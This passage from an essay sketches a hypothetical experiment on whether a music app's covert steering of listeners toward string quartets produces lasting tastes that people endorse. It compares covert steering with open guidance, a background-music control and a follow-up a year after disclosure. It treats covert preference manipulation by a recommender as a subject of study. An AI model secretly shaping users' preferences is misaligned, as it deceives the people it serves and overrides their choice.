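The last group would indicate how people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues define influence by a similar comparison, with how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. The background music would be a check on approval. If people who had heard a year of it were as grateful as people who had heard Haydn, their gratitude would be poor evidence that the app had helped them. (Nobody should run this part of the experiment with gambling clips.)

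After a year, the researchers would switch off the special recommendations and tell everyone what those recommendations had been, who had chosen them and why. Everyone could return to their old recommendations with one click. The researchers would then wait another year before checking who still sought out quartets unprompted and what they could hear in one that was new to them. They would also ask people whether they were glad to have any new taste and, separately, whether they were glad about how they had acquired it.

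Suppose that 300 people in each of the two quartet groups love quartets when the recommendations stop. If 200 of the openly guided listeners still seek them out a year later, but only 50 of the covertly guided ones do, then for most of the covert group, the taste depended on the app or didn't survive learning the truth. If the figure is 200 in both groups, covert steering is as good as open help at producing a lasting taste. The covertly guided listeners would have gained something worthwhile, but that wouldn't entitle a company to claim that they had chosen the change. Their answers to the last question would matter most in this case, because some of them might love the music and still object to what the app had done.
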